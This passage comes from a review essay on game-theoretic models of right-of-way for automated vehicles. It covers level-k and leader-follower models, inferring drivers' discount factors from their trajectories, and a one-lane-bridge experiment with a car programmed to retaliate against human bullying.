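The accommodating rule, which involves no strategic reasoning, did best in all four groups. Sarkar and colleagues don't find this surprising, since most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from these data whether drivers consider the oncoming driver's options or simply follow the norm. The earlier level-k model, a version of the model that most often gave the expected outcome in the pedestrian games, matched fewer than half of the games in every group.

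These percentages are easier to achieve than equally accurate forecasts, because a game counts as a match if any combination of driver types reproduces the observed behaviour. The researchers could therefore choose each driver's caution after seeing what the driver did. This helps the equilibrium model that accepts any safe enough action. It got its high scores by assuming that drivers care so little about safety that almost any action is acceptable. Sarkar and colleagues consider the new level-k model more plausible because it only has to assume that drivers are moderately cautious.

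Together, the two simple rules match every game, which Sarkar and colleagues consider a strength. But one rule favours waiting and the other favours going, and the model does not predict which rule a driver will follow or when the driver will switch. Impatience is one possible reason for switching. Left-turning drivers at the Canadian intersection often crept forward while they waited, and several models reproduced this poorly with a constant level of caution.

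A model that fits ordinary driving well is also not necessarily the safest planner. Sarkar and colleagues simulated three situations that often precede crashes, and collisions occurred in only one of them. In that situation, a driver in the wrong lane tries to merge just before an intersection. These runs ended in a crash 5.2% of the time with the new level-k model, 2.6% with the earlier one and 0.7% with the equilibrium model with the low safety standards. The equilibrium models had an advantage because their drivers know each other's type and so cannot misjudge it.

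### Priority as a weight, an input or a role

A modeller can also reward drivers for following the rule. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a safety payoff and a rule payoff:

payoff = β × safety + (1 − β) × rule.

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. At an all-way stop, the rule payoff for yielding is always 0.5. The rule payoff for going is 1 if the car arrived before every car whose path it crosses, and 0 otherwise. The rule therefore gives the first car to arrive an incentive of 0.5 × (1 − β) to go, and gives later cars an equal incentive to yield. Sarkar and colleagues' deduction only discourages violations. Liu and colleagues treat the duty to stop at the sign as a hard rule and remove illegal moves before the game begins, much as the norms in Morales and colleagues' simulation did.

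Liu and colleagues simulated a car that used only the rule payoff. It arrived first and went, the other car failed to yield, and they crashed. With the safety payoff included, the first car stopped in time.

The weighting also lets a car go before another that strictly has the right of way. In one simulation, the automated car arrived later than a second car, which had to yield to a third. When the automated car considered both other cars in a single game, it went ahead while the second car was waiting. When it played a separate game against each and took the more cautious answer, it yielded, which benefited no one.

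A third approach is to tell a learning program who has priority and let it work out what to do. Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, trained a driving policy for two roads that merge into one. Its inputs include the priority of the car's road, either 0 or 1, and a number for how cooperative the driver is. The car first practised among robot cars that always gave way to the main road and never let merging cars in. It then trained among copies of itself.

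The fully trained policy had no collisions in 100 random test scenarios, and its average speed was 17.5 metres per second. A version trained only among the rule-following robots completed 93% of the scenarios and averaged 13.8 metres per second. Cars using this version always yielded when merging, which held up the traffic behind them. Two of these cars collided when Hu and colleagues gave both roads high priority and the cars approached together. The comparison across the 100 scenarios may favour the full policy, because the other cars also used it.

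The trained cars treated priority as one consideration among several. A merging car that was clearly ahead sped up and went first, and the main-road car slowed to let it in. Main-road cars also braked slightly when another car was about equally close to the merge, even though they had priority.

It is less clear how the priority number affected the training rewards. Hu and colleagues write that a merging car should bear more of the blame for a collision with a car on the main road. But their printed formula gives a penalty of 10 to the car with priority and only 5 to the car without it.

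Hu and colleagues' explanation of the discount factor, that it makes a car with a small reward hurry, is also doubtful. They set γ to 0.9 with five decisions per second, which comes to 0.59 per second, almost the same as in Sarkar and colleagues' games. A car earns between 5 and 20 points for getting through the merge, and more cooperative cars earn more. With this γ, a one-second delay reduces the reward by about 41%, or 2 points out of 5 and 8 out of 20, so the car with the larger reward has more to gain by hurrying. In the simulations, the more cooperative cars did take longer to merge, as intended, but discounting does not explain why.

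The leader-follower model from the opening section encodes priority more directly, by giving each car a role. Li and colleagues reinforce the roles by having leaders plan with smaller safety margins than followers. They set the cars' starting positions and speeds from traffic video recorded in Canmore, Alberta, and found that the model satisfactorily reproduced one scene with three cars and one with four. They tested only these two scenes, both from an intersection with traffic lights.

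They also ran 100 random simulations for each combination of intersection type and number of cars. At three-way and four-way intersections, groups of two or four cars always got through, and groups of up to ten did so in more than 90% of runs. With ten cars at a five-way intersection, the success rate fell to 84%. When every car in a conflict has stopped, the model lets each one edge forward with some probability, so that one of them breaks the deadlock. Most collisions happened when two or more cars edged forward at once.

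In another simulation, a car that should have gone second waited for the car that had priority over it. A third car had no right-of-way rule and estimated the other drivers' reasoning levels from their behaviour. It classified the waiting car's driver as cautious and went ahead, and the waiting car let it pass.

### When both cars think they lead

Leader and follower roles settle who goes first only if both drivers agree on who leads. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, object that drivers often have no way to reach this agreement. In their example, a driver comes up behind a stopped vehicle and wants to move into the next lane, where another car is driving alongside. If the first driver leads, they change lanes and the second makes room. If the second leads, they keep going and the first slows down. If both think they lead, neither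 gives way and they crash. If both think they follow, each waits for the other. Geary and Gouk call such a disagreement a conflict.

In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) simulated all four cases with different starting positions. They stopped each run after 10 seconds and scored any failure as the maximum time.

| Who each car thinks leads | Average time until both finish |
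|---|---|
| Both think the car in the other lane leads | 4.87 s |
| Both think the car changing lanes leads | 6.25 s |
| Each thinks it leads itself | 9.89 s |
| Each thinks the other leads | 10.0 s |

When both cars took the lead, they almost always failed to complete the manoeuvre safely, and when both followed, they never completed it at all. Even when they agreed on who would lead, some runs ended in a collision because one car tried to merge in front of a car in the other lane that had started ahead of it.

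To compare models, Geary and Gouk measure how often two drivers would disagree if each had a random degree of concern for the other's payoff. In a standard leader-follower game with the payoffs of the lane-change example, the drivers would always disagree. If each driver weighs the other's payoff and also allows for the other doing the same, they disagree in about 39% of pairings. Two very considerate drivers still disagree, because both give way.

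The objection is strongest for lane changes, since Geary and Gouk accept that order of arrival can settle the roles at an intersection. Drivers still have to perceive the same order, which is easy in Li and colleagues' simulation because both cars use the same distances. They can both end up as followers but never both as leaders. Two real cars with separate sensors might each conclude that it is nearer.

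*ALGAMES* (2019), which presents a fast method for solving driving games, makes a related criticism. If each car's payoff depends only on its own movement and both cars fix their plans in advance, the leader may ignore the risk of collision entirely. This can make the leader too aggressive and the follower too passive.

Disagreement over roles is less dangerous if the leader also accounts for the risk of a crash and keeps revising its plan. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, simulated two cars that started from rest and were both programmed to lead. One of them yielded, so something other than their roles must have determined which went first. In another run, the leader started from rest while the follower was already moving, and the collision penalty could outweigh the leader's role and make it yield. When the cars had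 no roles and started identically, the equilibrium controller made both yield, which avoided a crash but did not establish which car should go first.

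## Short-sighted and far-sighted road users: estimating the discount factor from their movements

Sarkar et al. and Hu et al. chose the discount factors in their driving games in advance instead of measuring how much real drivers discount. In principle, people's movements should reveal this, because someone who cares about the next five seconds will start braking earlier than someone who cares only about the next second. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park et al., 2024) uses this idea to estimate a separate γ, the discount factor within an encounter, for each road user.

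### Who brakes early

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A driver makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and will crash unless she slows down. The crash carries a penalty of 100, and slowing down carries a penalty of 10. With n steps left and a discount factor of γ, the crash counts for 100 × γ^n, so she slows only if that is more than 10. A short-sighted driver with γ = 0.9 starts to slow about 2.2 seconds before impact, which at 50 km/h is about 30 metres from the conflict point. A far-sighted driver with γ = 0.99 starts about 23 seconds before impact, more than 300 metres away at the same speed.

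Other road users can't see a driver's γ. If a short-sighted driver still isn't slowing three seconds before the conflict point, that driver looks determined to go first. In a game of chicken, the best reply to such a driver is to wait, so a short-sighted driver may get priority without having tried to take it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a robot may take evasive action too early if it overestimates the other driver's foresight, which is unexpected and creates a risk of its own.

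A real driver can also postpone braking and then brake harder. Suppose braking gently now carries a penalty of 10 and braking hard one second later carries a penalty of 20. With γ = 0.9 per 0.1-second step, the later penalty counts for only 7, so the driver waits. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 18, so she brakes now. Both drivers avoid the crash, but the short-sighted one leaves other road users unsure for another second whether she will brake.

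The effect reverses if pushing ahead takes effort now. Suppose accelerating hard carries a penalty of 5, and passing first brings a reward of 20, but only 5 seconds later. A far-sighted driver with γ = 0.99 values that reward at 12.1 now and pushes ahead, while a short-sighted driver with γ = 0.9 values it at 0.1 and doesn't.

### Working backwards from a path

In an ordinary game model, researchers specify what each player wants and compute how the players will move. In an inverse game, they start from the observed movements and look for the aims that best explain them. Armstrong and colleagues give each road user a total cost over T time steps:

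total cost = γ × C₁ + γ² × C₂ + … + γ^T × C_T.

Here C₁ is the cost at the first step, C₂ the cost at the second, and so on. For pedestrians and delivery robots, the cost at each step rises with the squared distance to their destination, how hard they accelerate, and how far they intrude on a safety distance around others. For cars, the cost also rises when they leave the middle of their lane.

The formula has no term for the right of way, so the order of passing must come from positions, speeds and these costs. A low γ also has two opposing effects. A short-sighted robot is slow to dodge, but it is also slow to get going, because the penalty for accelerating is immediate while the benefit of being closer to the destination comes later.

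Armstrong and colleagues assume that the road users are in an open-loop Nash equilibrium. "Open-loop" means each road user commits to a complete plan at the start, knowing only where everyone is at that moment. Because these equilibria are generally too hard to compute, the program computes a local version instead, comparing each plan only with slightly different ones.

The search for γ then runs in a loop:

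1. Guess each road user's destination and γ.
2. Compute the equilibrium plans for those guesses.
3. Measure how far the plans are from the observed paths, giving less weight to less reliable measurements.
4. Work out how a small change in each guess would shift the equilibrium, and adjust the guesses to reduce the mismatch.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guesses settle, up to 500 times. It prevents γ from becoming negative but allows values above 1, which would mean that a road user cares more about later costs than present ones.

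### Two robots, one German junction and a simulator

The first experiment imitates a crossing at the University of Texas at Austin where all pedestrians get a green light together and many cross diagonally. Armstrong and colleagues simulated two short-sighted delivery robots that start at neighbouring corners and cross each other's path. Each run lasts 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. The researchers added measurement noise to the paths at 50 levels, up to a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and drew 50 noisy versions at each level. They then tried to recover the robots' movements from these 2,500 versions.

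For comparison, they ran the same program with γ fixed at 1. The version that estimated γ reproduced the paths much more accurately, and in one representative run its estimate was within 0.3% of the true value.

The second experiment uses drone footage of real traffic in Aachen. Two pedestrians use a crossing while a car tries to turn and a second car waits behind it to go straight on. The encounter lasts about 6.5 seconds, and the researchers used every sixth frame, which gives steps of 0.24 seconds. Estimating γ again produced paths closer to the real ones than fixing it at 1 did. Armstrong and colleagues report that it reduced the error by more than 33% on average.

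The error is a squared distance, so the improvement looks larger than it would in metres. If the 33% improvement is in squared distance, the typical distance between the predicted and actual paths shrank by about 18%.

In the third experiment, an automated car turned left among three other cars in Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's traffic recordings. Every 0.1 seconds, the car estimated the other drivers' aims and discount factors from their previous second of movement and planned its own next second. In 50 runs with different measurement noise, it stayed more than 6 metres from every other car and reliably approached its goal.

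### What the 33% can support

The result from Waymax doesn't show that estimating γ made the car safer, because Armstrong and colleagues report no runs with γ fixed at 1 for comparison. The planning period also limits what γ can mean in that experiment, because a car that plans only one second ahead ignores everything after that, even with γ = 1.

In the other two experiments, the comparison method fixes γ at 1, a value the method that estimates γ can also use. If both searches find their best solution, the method that estimates γ therefore fits the observed paths at least as well. In Aachen it has four extra parameters, one for each road user, so it would probably fit somewhat better even if nobody discounted. A fairer test would give the comparison method another adjustable parameter for each road user, such as how much they dislike accelerating.

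The 2,500 noisy versions of the Aachen encounter don't make up for this, because they all come from the same four people. They show that the method tolerates noisy sensors, but not that it would work for other drivers. The robot experiment took its true paths from simulated players who did discount, so it shows that the method can detect short-sightedness where it exists. The only evidence on whether people are short-sighted in this way is the single encounter in Aachen, which the method did not reproduce exactly even without noise. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to the simple cost formulas and to the assumption that people commit to a plan at the start, when they actually keep reacting to one another.

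The robot crossing also shows that a path can reveal little about γ. Armstrong and colleagues gave the program the true destinations and varied only the two discount factors. The fit hardly changed as long as the robots had similar values and both were above about 0.5. Since each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a γ of 0.5 means that a cost one second away counts for only a thousandth of its value. The paths therefore barely distinguish two robots that almost ignore what happens a second ahead from two that give it full weight. The researchers attribute this to the symmetry of the crossing. To help the program, they added a small penalty that pulls the estimates towards 1, so the penalty influences the estimates when the paths contain little information about γ.

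This makes it harder to explain why the method with γ fixed at 1 performed poorly, because two robots with γ = 1 also meet both conditions for a good fit. One possible reason is that the method also had to estimate the destinations and got them wrong. Another is that the researchers scaled the errors relative to the largest one, so a difference that looks small on their chart may still matter in metres.

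In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) show why it matters whether a model fits past behaviour or predicts new behaviour. They fitted a game without discounting to 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C., adjusting up to ten parameters for each vehicle. It reproduced the vehicles' positions with an average error of 1.00 metre. The error was 1.03 metres for a version in which drivers assume that others won't react to them, and 1.05 metres for one in which all drivers together minimise their total cost. The three models therefore fit the data almost equally well.

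The researchers then predicted each vehicle's movements from its route and average values for similar vehicles, leaving out that vehicle's own data. The errors rose to 7.45 metres for the game, 7.78 for the version without reactions and 7.77 for the cooperative version. The game's advantage was larger for vehicles with another road user nearby. Nobody has published a comparable test, across hundreds of encounters, of whether adding γ improves predictions for new drivers, though Khakpour and colleagues' data would allow one.

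### Short-sighted, careless or confident

Even with plenty of data, γ is hard to separate from the cost a driver assigns to a crash. The driver in the earlier example, with γ = 0.9 and a crash cost of 100, slows about 2.2 seconds before impact. A far-sighted driver with γ = 0.99 would slow at the same moment if her crash cost were only 12.5. The two can be told apart only when the cost of slowing changes.

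| Driver | Slowing costs 5 | Slowing costs 10 | Slowing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted:** γ = 0.9, crash costs 100 | Slows 2.8 s before impact | Slows 2.2 s before | Slows 1.5 s before |
| **Careless:** γ = 0.99, crash costs 12.5 | Slows 9.1 s before impact | Slows 2.2 s before | Never slows |

The difference matters when an automated vehicle is about to cross. If the other driver is in a hurry, so that the penalty for slowing is 20, a short-sighted driver will still brake, though late, but a careless one won't brake at all. A vehicle that misclassifies a careless driver as short-sighted will wrongly predict that the driver will brake.

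The second row also describes a driver who is neither short-sighted nor careless but expects the other driver to yield. If she counts a crash as a loss of 100 and thinks there is only one chance in eight that the other car will keep coming, her expected loss is 12.5. A driver with the right of way may well think like this. A method that leaves out priority might then give her a low γ simply because she trusts the rule. Similarly, a driver who slows early because the law requires him to give way could appear far-sighted, as could one who slows out of regard for the other person.

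Other researchers keep foresight fixed and estimate other parameters. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) estimates the weights in each agent's cost function. In their study of 1,678 junction games, Sarkar and colleagues varied how much safety each driver insisted on. Of those games, 264 came from the same collection of German drone recordings as the Aachen encounter. The same kind of traffic can therefore be explained by either foresight or caution, depending on which parameter the researchers allow to vary.

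Economists have the same difficulty with firms and consumers. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) explain that data on how often people make each choice can't identify the discount factor without further assumptions about payoffs. Most studies therefore fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it often find lower values. Even with an added assumption, the estimate may be a range. By assuming that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, Hao and colleagues narrowed the yearly discount factor of one group of Iowa farmers to between 0.68 and 0.85.

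One way to estimate the discount factor is to find something that changes only future payoffs and see whether people respond to it. At a junction, this might be a queue on the far side, which removes the benefit of passing first but leaves the immediate payoff from accelerating unchanged. A driver who accelerates just as hard when the queue is there probably gives later gains little weight. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that this kind of evidence narrows the possible discount factors to a finite set, which may contain more than one value.

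Comparing people who look different distances ahead can also help. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behaviour under two different discount factors. The proof applies to agents whose choices are partly random, and it requires the observer to know both discount factors.

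Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, do not assume that the observer knows the agents' discount factors. They show that a wrong discount factor can lead to a reward function that reproduces the behaviour perfectly but is wrong. But in their experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors fitted everyone's behaviour. Those agents all had the same goals and differed only in their discount factors. Drivers at a junction also differ in their goals, since one may be late for work and another driving for pleasure.

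A low estimate may also result from too little data. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), rewards learned from a few demonstrations work better in new situations if they are learned with a lower discount factor or a shorter horizon, because this reduces overfitting. A low γ that predicts well after one second of observation is therefore weak evidence that the driver is short-sighted.

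### Late because the driver noticed late

Drivers may also brake late because they react to where the other car was a moment ago. Khakpour and colleagues include this delay in their model and estimate a median of 1.31 seconds for vehicles with others nearby. In the earlier example, that delay would make a driver who decides to slow 3.5 seconds before impact look like one who slows at 2.2 seconds, even without any discounting.

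The evidence for the delay is mixed. Including it reduced the average error for these vehicles from 0.93 to 0.88 metres, but it did not significantly improve predictions for new drivers when the researchers used group averages. For half of the vehicles they checked, changing the delay affected the fit too little to determine the delay precisely.

The weight on avoiding a conflict was even harder to estimate. For 71% of the vehicles checked, the recorded paths could not determine it, because crossing vehicles stayed so far apart that the term rarely had any effect. A discount factor on future danger would also be difficult to estimate from the same recordings, because most everyday encounters don't come close enough to a crash.

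Yet this weight matters a great deal when a crash is possible. Khakpour and colleagues created 93 simulated conflicts by shifting vehicles so that they would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. The vehicles also adjusted earlier and so braked more gently, which an observer might take for greater foresight.

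### When patience changes on the way

A single γ also assumes that people discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic. Under hyperbolic discounting, a payoff t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. The weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly, so people can change their minds as an event approaches.

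Suppose a driver who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per second is 10 seconds from a crossing. Giving way there carries a penalty of 10, while pushing through leads to a confrontation two seconds later with a penalty of 15. From 10 seconds away, she discounts these penalties to 10/11, or 0.91, and 15/13, or 1.15, so she intends to give way. When she arrives, giving way carries its full penalty of 10, but the confrontation is discounted to 15/3, or 5, so she pushes through. With a constant γ, her preference would have stayed the same. An automated vehicle that estimated her γ early in the approach could therefore be wrong about what she does at the crossing.

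Skalse and Abate prove that even complete knowledge of how a person who discounts hyperbolically behaves may not reveal enough about her preferences to determine her best course of action. The research they cite doesn't settle whether people discount this way over a few seconds of driving. Armstrong and colleagues' formula could accommodate other forms of discounting, but they tested only constant discounting. They suggest that drivers may look further ahead in complicated situations such as merging than on an empty motorway, in which case the discount factor γ would reflect the situation as much as the person.

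### Comparing discount factors across papers

Discount factors from models with different time steps can be compared by raising each to the power of 1 divided by its model's step length in seconds, which gives a value per second. The table lists these per-second values for several discount factors from the driving models and examples.

| Where the value comes from | Discount factor per step | Step length | Discount factor per second | Time until a payoff counts half |
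|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction games with a penalty for taking priority | 0.5 | 1.3 s | 0.59 | 1.3 s |
| Merging policy trained among copies of itself | 0.9 | 0.2 s | 0.59 | 1.3 s |
| Short-sighted driver in the example | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 0.35 | 0.7 s |
| Far-sighted driver in the example | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 0.90 | 6.9 s |
| Lowest value with a nearly unchanged fit at the robot crossing | 0.5 | 0.1 s | 0.001 | 0.1 s |

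When converted to discount factors per second, the two values of 0.5 in the table differ by a factor of almost 600. Even within Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a γ of 0.9 would mean 0.35 per second at the robot crossing and 0.64 per second in Aachen. The discount factor of 0.8 per step in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (2018) would be 0.8 per second with one-second steps but 0.11 per second with steps of a tenth of a second.

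*Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* (2023) sets γ to 1, meaning no discounting, on the grounds that drivers usually finish their trips within a limited time and value future and immediate rewards equally. A limited trip removes one mathematical reason for discounting, because the total reward stays finite without it. But it doesn't show that drivers give a crash five seconds away the same weight as one that is about to happen.

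The simulated vehicles in that study also weren't polite when they gave full weight to the future. At a junction without traffic lights, pairs of automated vehicles learned one driving policy that put more weight on avoiding collisions and a selfish one that put more weight on their own travel time. In many of the pairings, a vehicle did better with the selfish policy whichever policy the other used.

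## Cooperation under threat of retaliation: the one-lane bridge experiment

A driver who cares as much about the next ten seconds as about the present moment may still take another's right of way, because pushing in often benefits him within that encounter. Expecting to meet the same party again gives him a separate reason to wait. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this by having people share a one-lane bridge with a virtual automated car that retaliated when they pushed in.

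### Why repetition can uphold a rule

The theory behind the experiment is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists widely knew it in the 1950s although nobody had published it. According to the theorem, people who keep meeting can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than the worst outcome the others could force on them, as long as they care enough about future meetings. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the usual argument. Everyone keeps to the arrangement until someone breaks it, and from then on the others hold that person's payoff as low as they can. Someone who discounts the future only a little would lose more from this punishment than they could gain by breaking the arrangement.

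Suppose two neighbours meet every morning at a one-lane bridge. Either could block it indefinitely, so almost any arrangement is better for both than a feud. They could keep to a rule that the nearer car goes first, or a rule that the older driver goes first. The folk theorem, like the game of chicken, doesn't determine which rule they will follow.

In Morales and colleagues' simulation, each encounter gave cars a reason to follow a shared rule, because breaking it meant a crash. That reason disappears when one party always yields, as a very cautious automated car does. The threat of retaliation in a later encounter could give the other party a new reason to follow the rule.

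Punishing usually hurts the punisher too. A driver who blocks the bridge is also stuck on it, so he may prefer not to retaliate. Fudenberg and Maskin describe one solution, which is to punish only long enough to cancel the offender's gain, and to punish anyone who fails to carry out a punishment. An easier solution for engineers is to program the retaliation in advance.

Cooperation can also fail when both sides know which meeting is their last. Neither can retaliate afterwards, so both may as well cheat in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the meeting before, and so on back to the first. But if the car is programmed to retaliate, its behaviour in the last meeting still depends on what the driver did in the one before, so the driver can cheat without facing retaliation only in the last meeting.

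### A punishment with a cap

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the policy that earns it the most when the follower replies as well as he can. On the bridge, this means that the car always goes first, whichever car was nearer. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge for ever. Cooper and colleagues define a "Stackelberg punishment" that lies between the two:

maximise the car's payoff, on condition that the other driver's payoff is at most θ.

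The researchers choose the cap θ and again assume that the driver replies as well as he can. To solve the game, they reduced the bridge to four positions for each car and let the cars take turns moving, up to ten times each, which gives a game tree of about 2.6 million nodes. The program works backwards from the ends of the tree and records which pairs of payoffs the car can bring about from each node. Where the car moves, it can take any branch or randomize between branches. Where the driver moves, the program keeps only outcomes that he would accept if the car made his alternatives as unattractive as possible. At the starting position, the program picks the pair that is best for the car and satisfies the cap.

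Each player's payoff is $0.13 less $0.01 for every two-second step before reaching the far side. Every second costs the same, so nobody discounts within a round and γ is in effect 1. Three kinds of behaviour emerge:

| Cap on the driver's payoff | What the car does |
|---|---|
| $0.12 or more | Lets the driver cross first |
| From $0.10 to just under $0.12 | Crosses first at full speed, even if the driver was nearer |
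| Below $0.10 | Crosses first and slowly, waiting on the bridge for longer if the cap is lower |

Cooper and colleagues set the cap at $0.02, which makes the car block the driver for 18 seconds. These payoffs do not include the right-of-way norm, which only determines when the car punishes. The car normally follows the rule that the nearer car goes first, but it switches to punishment for one round if the other driver has just broken that rule.

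### Twenty rounds at the bridge

The researchers recruited 55 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each played 20 rounds, steering a car with the arrow keys and earning money by the formula above. In each round, one car started noticeably nearer the bridge and so had the right of way. Each participant drove the nearer car in half the rounds.

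For the 18 people in the control group, the car backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge even though the car was nearer, and it did not retaliate. Cooper and colleagues call this bullying, and they also count rounds in which a participant blocked the car until the 26-second limit. For the 37 people in the experimental group, the car honked as it backed off, then blocked the bridge in the next round, honking throughout. If the participant didn't bully it in that round, it went back to following the rule.

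About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. In the control group, all 16 participants who bullied it did so more than once, and one explained that the other car was "completely submissive". In the experimental group, 14 of the 31 who bullied it did so only once. Cooper and colleagues report a probability of 0.0016 that a gap at least this large would arise if the treatment had made no difference.

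The other 17 bullied the car again after it had blocked them, though most of this group stopped within a few rounds. Participants who knew the car's program and cared only about money would not have bullied it before the last round. The payoffs therefore predict the direction of the effect better than its size, partly because people first had to find out what the car would do. Money also doesn't explain why two control participants never bullied a car that always gave in.

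Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the experimental group. The car's driving seemed fair to 91% of the control group and 85% of the experimental group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people accepted the retaliation as fair, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of goodwill.

The horn makes it harder to say what changed people's behaviour, because only the experimental group heard it. Being honked at is unpleasant, and it tells a driver he has done something wrong. Cooper and colleagues found informally that without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. Comments after the experiment suggest that the lost money mattered most. One participant wrote that the car's slow crossing in the next round quickly wiped out whatever he had gained. A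 group that heard the horn but faced no retaliation would have separated the effect of the horn from that of the retaliation.

Twenty rounds in one sitting also can't show whether the effect lasts. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people adapt to a car that keeps using the same tactic. A driver who slows the first few times an automated car edges into his lane may later speed up to keep it out. This is less of a problem for the bridge car, because drivers who adapt to it do best if they stop bullying it.

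Its consistency may also have helped people learn. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated games in which people infer a car's policy from its earlier actions. People can learn a fixed response from a single encounter but need longer to learn a partly random policy. In the paper's driving simulator, the car did better with less random policies, even though these would have done worse against drivers who knew the policy from the start.

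### How much the next encounter has to count

Cooper and colleagues don't calculate how much a driver must care about the next round for the threat to work, but a threshold follows from their payoffs. By pushing in, a participant earns $0.12 instead of $0.10, a gain of $0.02. In the next round he earns at most $0.02. Without the retaliation he would have earned $0.10 if the car was nearer or $0.12 if he was, so he loses $0.08 or $0.10. Bullying therefore fails to pay if

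δ × 0.08 > 0.02, so δ > 0.25, when the car is nearer in the next round, or

δ × 0.10 > 0.02, so δ > 0.20, when the participant is.

Almost anyone playing 20 rounds in a row for money would pass this test. A cent in round 8 is worth as much as a cent in round 7, so δ was close to 1, and players lost a net $0.06 to $0.08 each time they bullied before the last round.

On a public road, the driver may never meet that car again. The δ in the opening section included the chance of meeting again. Here, δ is only the weight the driver gives to the next encounter with anyone, and m is the chance that this encounter is with the same car or one that shares its record. The threat deters the driver from pushing in only if δ × m is greater than a threshold of 0.20 to 0.25. If m is 10%, a δ of 0.99 gives 0.099, so the driver still gains by pushing in.

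Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive a condition of the same form for computer players that learn from experience. In their model, a player who helps another loses c, and the other gains b. Helping only those with a good reputation is stable if the discount factor (δ here, γ in their paper) times the chance of seeing the other player's reputation is greater than c/b.

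The 10% result assumes that the record lapses after one encounter. If the car keeps the record until the two meet again, retaliation is only postponed, and its weight becomes δm/(1 − δ(1 − m)). This is the sum of the discounted chances that they meet again at the next encounter, the one after that, and so on. The table gives the δ needed for the threat to work when a punished round costs $0.08.

| Chance that any given encounter is with a car that has the record | Record lapses after one encounter | Record lasts until they meet |
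|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 25% | Impossible | 0.57 |
| 10% | Impossible | 0.77 |
| 1% | Impossible | 0.97 |

A long memory can therefore make up for rare meetings, at least for drivers who give enough weight to future rounds. The severity of the punishment also matters. Suppose the car never blocked anyone but, after one offence, always went first at normal speed. The offender would lose $0.02 in the half of rounds in which he was nearer and nothing in the others, or $0.01 on average. Even if he met the same car every time, he would gain by pushing in unless δ was above two-thirds.

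### Making strangers' meetings count

In *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* (2020), Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, proposes that companies pool their fleets' records and agree on who should make room for whom. If one company's car cuts in against the agreement, all the other companies' cars stop making room for that company's entire fleet. Few companies would risk this, because a fleet meets the others all day and its m is high.

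Human drivers haven't signed any agreement, but automated cars can identify them by their licence plates. Templeton suggests that a fleet could stop extending courtesies, such as leaving a gap to merge, to a driver who has made several selfish moves. This would be legal, but it is a much milder punishment than an 18-second block, so the fleet would have to keep its records for longer or meet the driver more often to have the same effect. If the cars that share a record make up 10% of traffic, m is only about 10%.

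Economists disagree about how much information such schemes need. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community whose members keep changing partners can sometimes sustain cooperation even if members know only what has happened to them. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) argues that this result is fragile, because if a few people may behave irrationally, cooperation requires sanctions against particular offenders, and therefore a good deal of shared information. Many drivers are distracted or reckless whatever the consequences, so Wolitzky's case seems closer to real traffic.

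Wolitzky also points out that people with a bad online rating can leave and come back under a new name, so no punishment can make them worse off than a newcomer. Traffic would have the same weakness, since a driver in a rental car would also appear to be a newcomer.

Bitar, Watling and Romano (2022), in *How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?*, list the bridge experiment among several proposals they consider merely reactionary and unlikely to work in the long term. They model vehicle types as competing populations, in which human drivers always push ahead of automated cars. The first few automated cars do worse than the human drivers around them, so people don't buy them. They propose letting automated cars coordinate with one another by radio and subsidising them until they make up half of traffic. They don't model retaliation, but the calculation above supports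 part of their objection, because a small fleet rarely meets the same driver twice. Its threats of retaliation therefore have the least effect while the fleet is small, which is when it most needs them.

### Showing drivers a record

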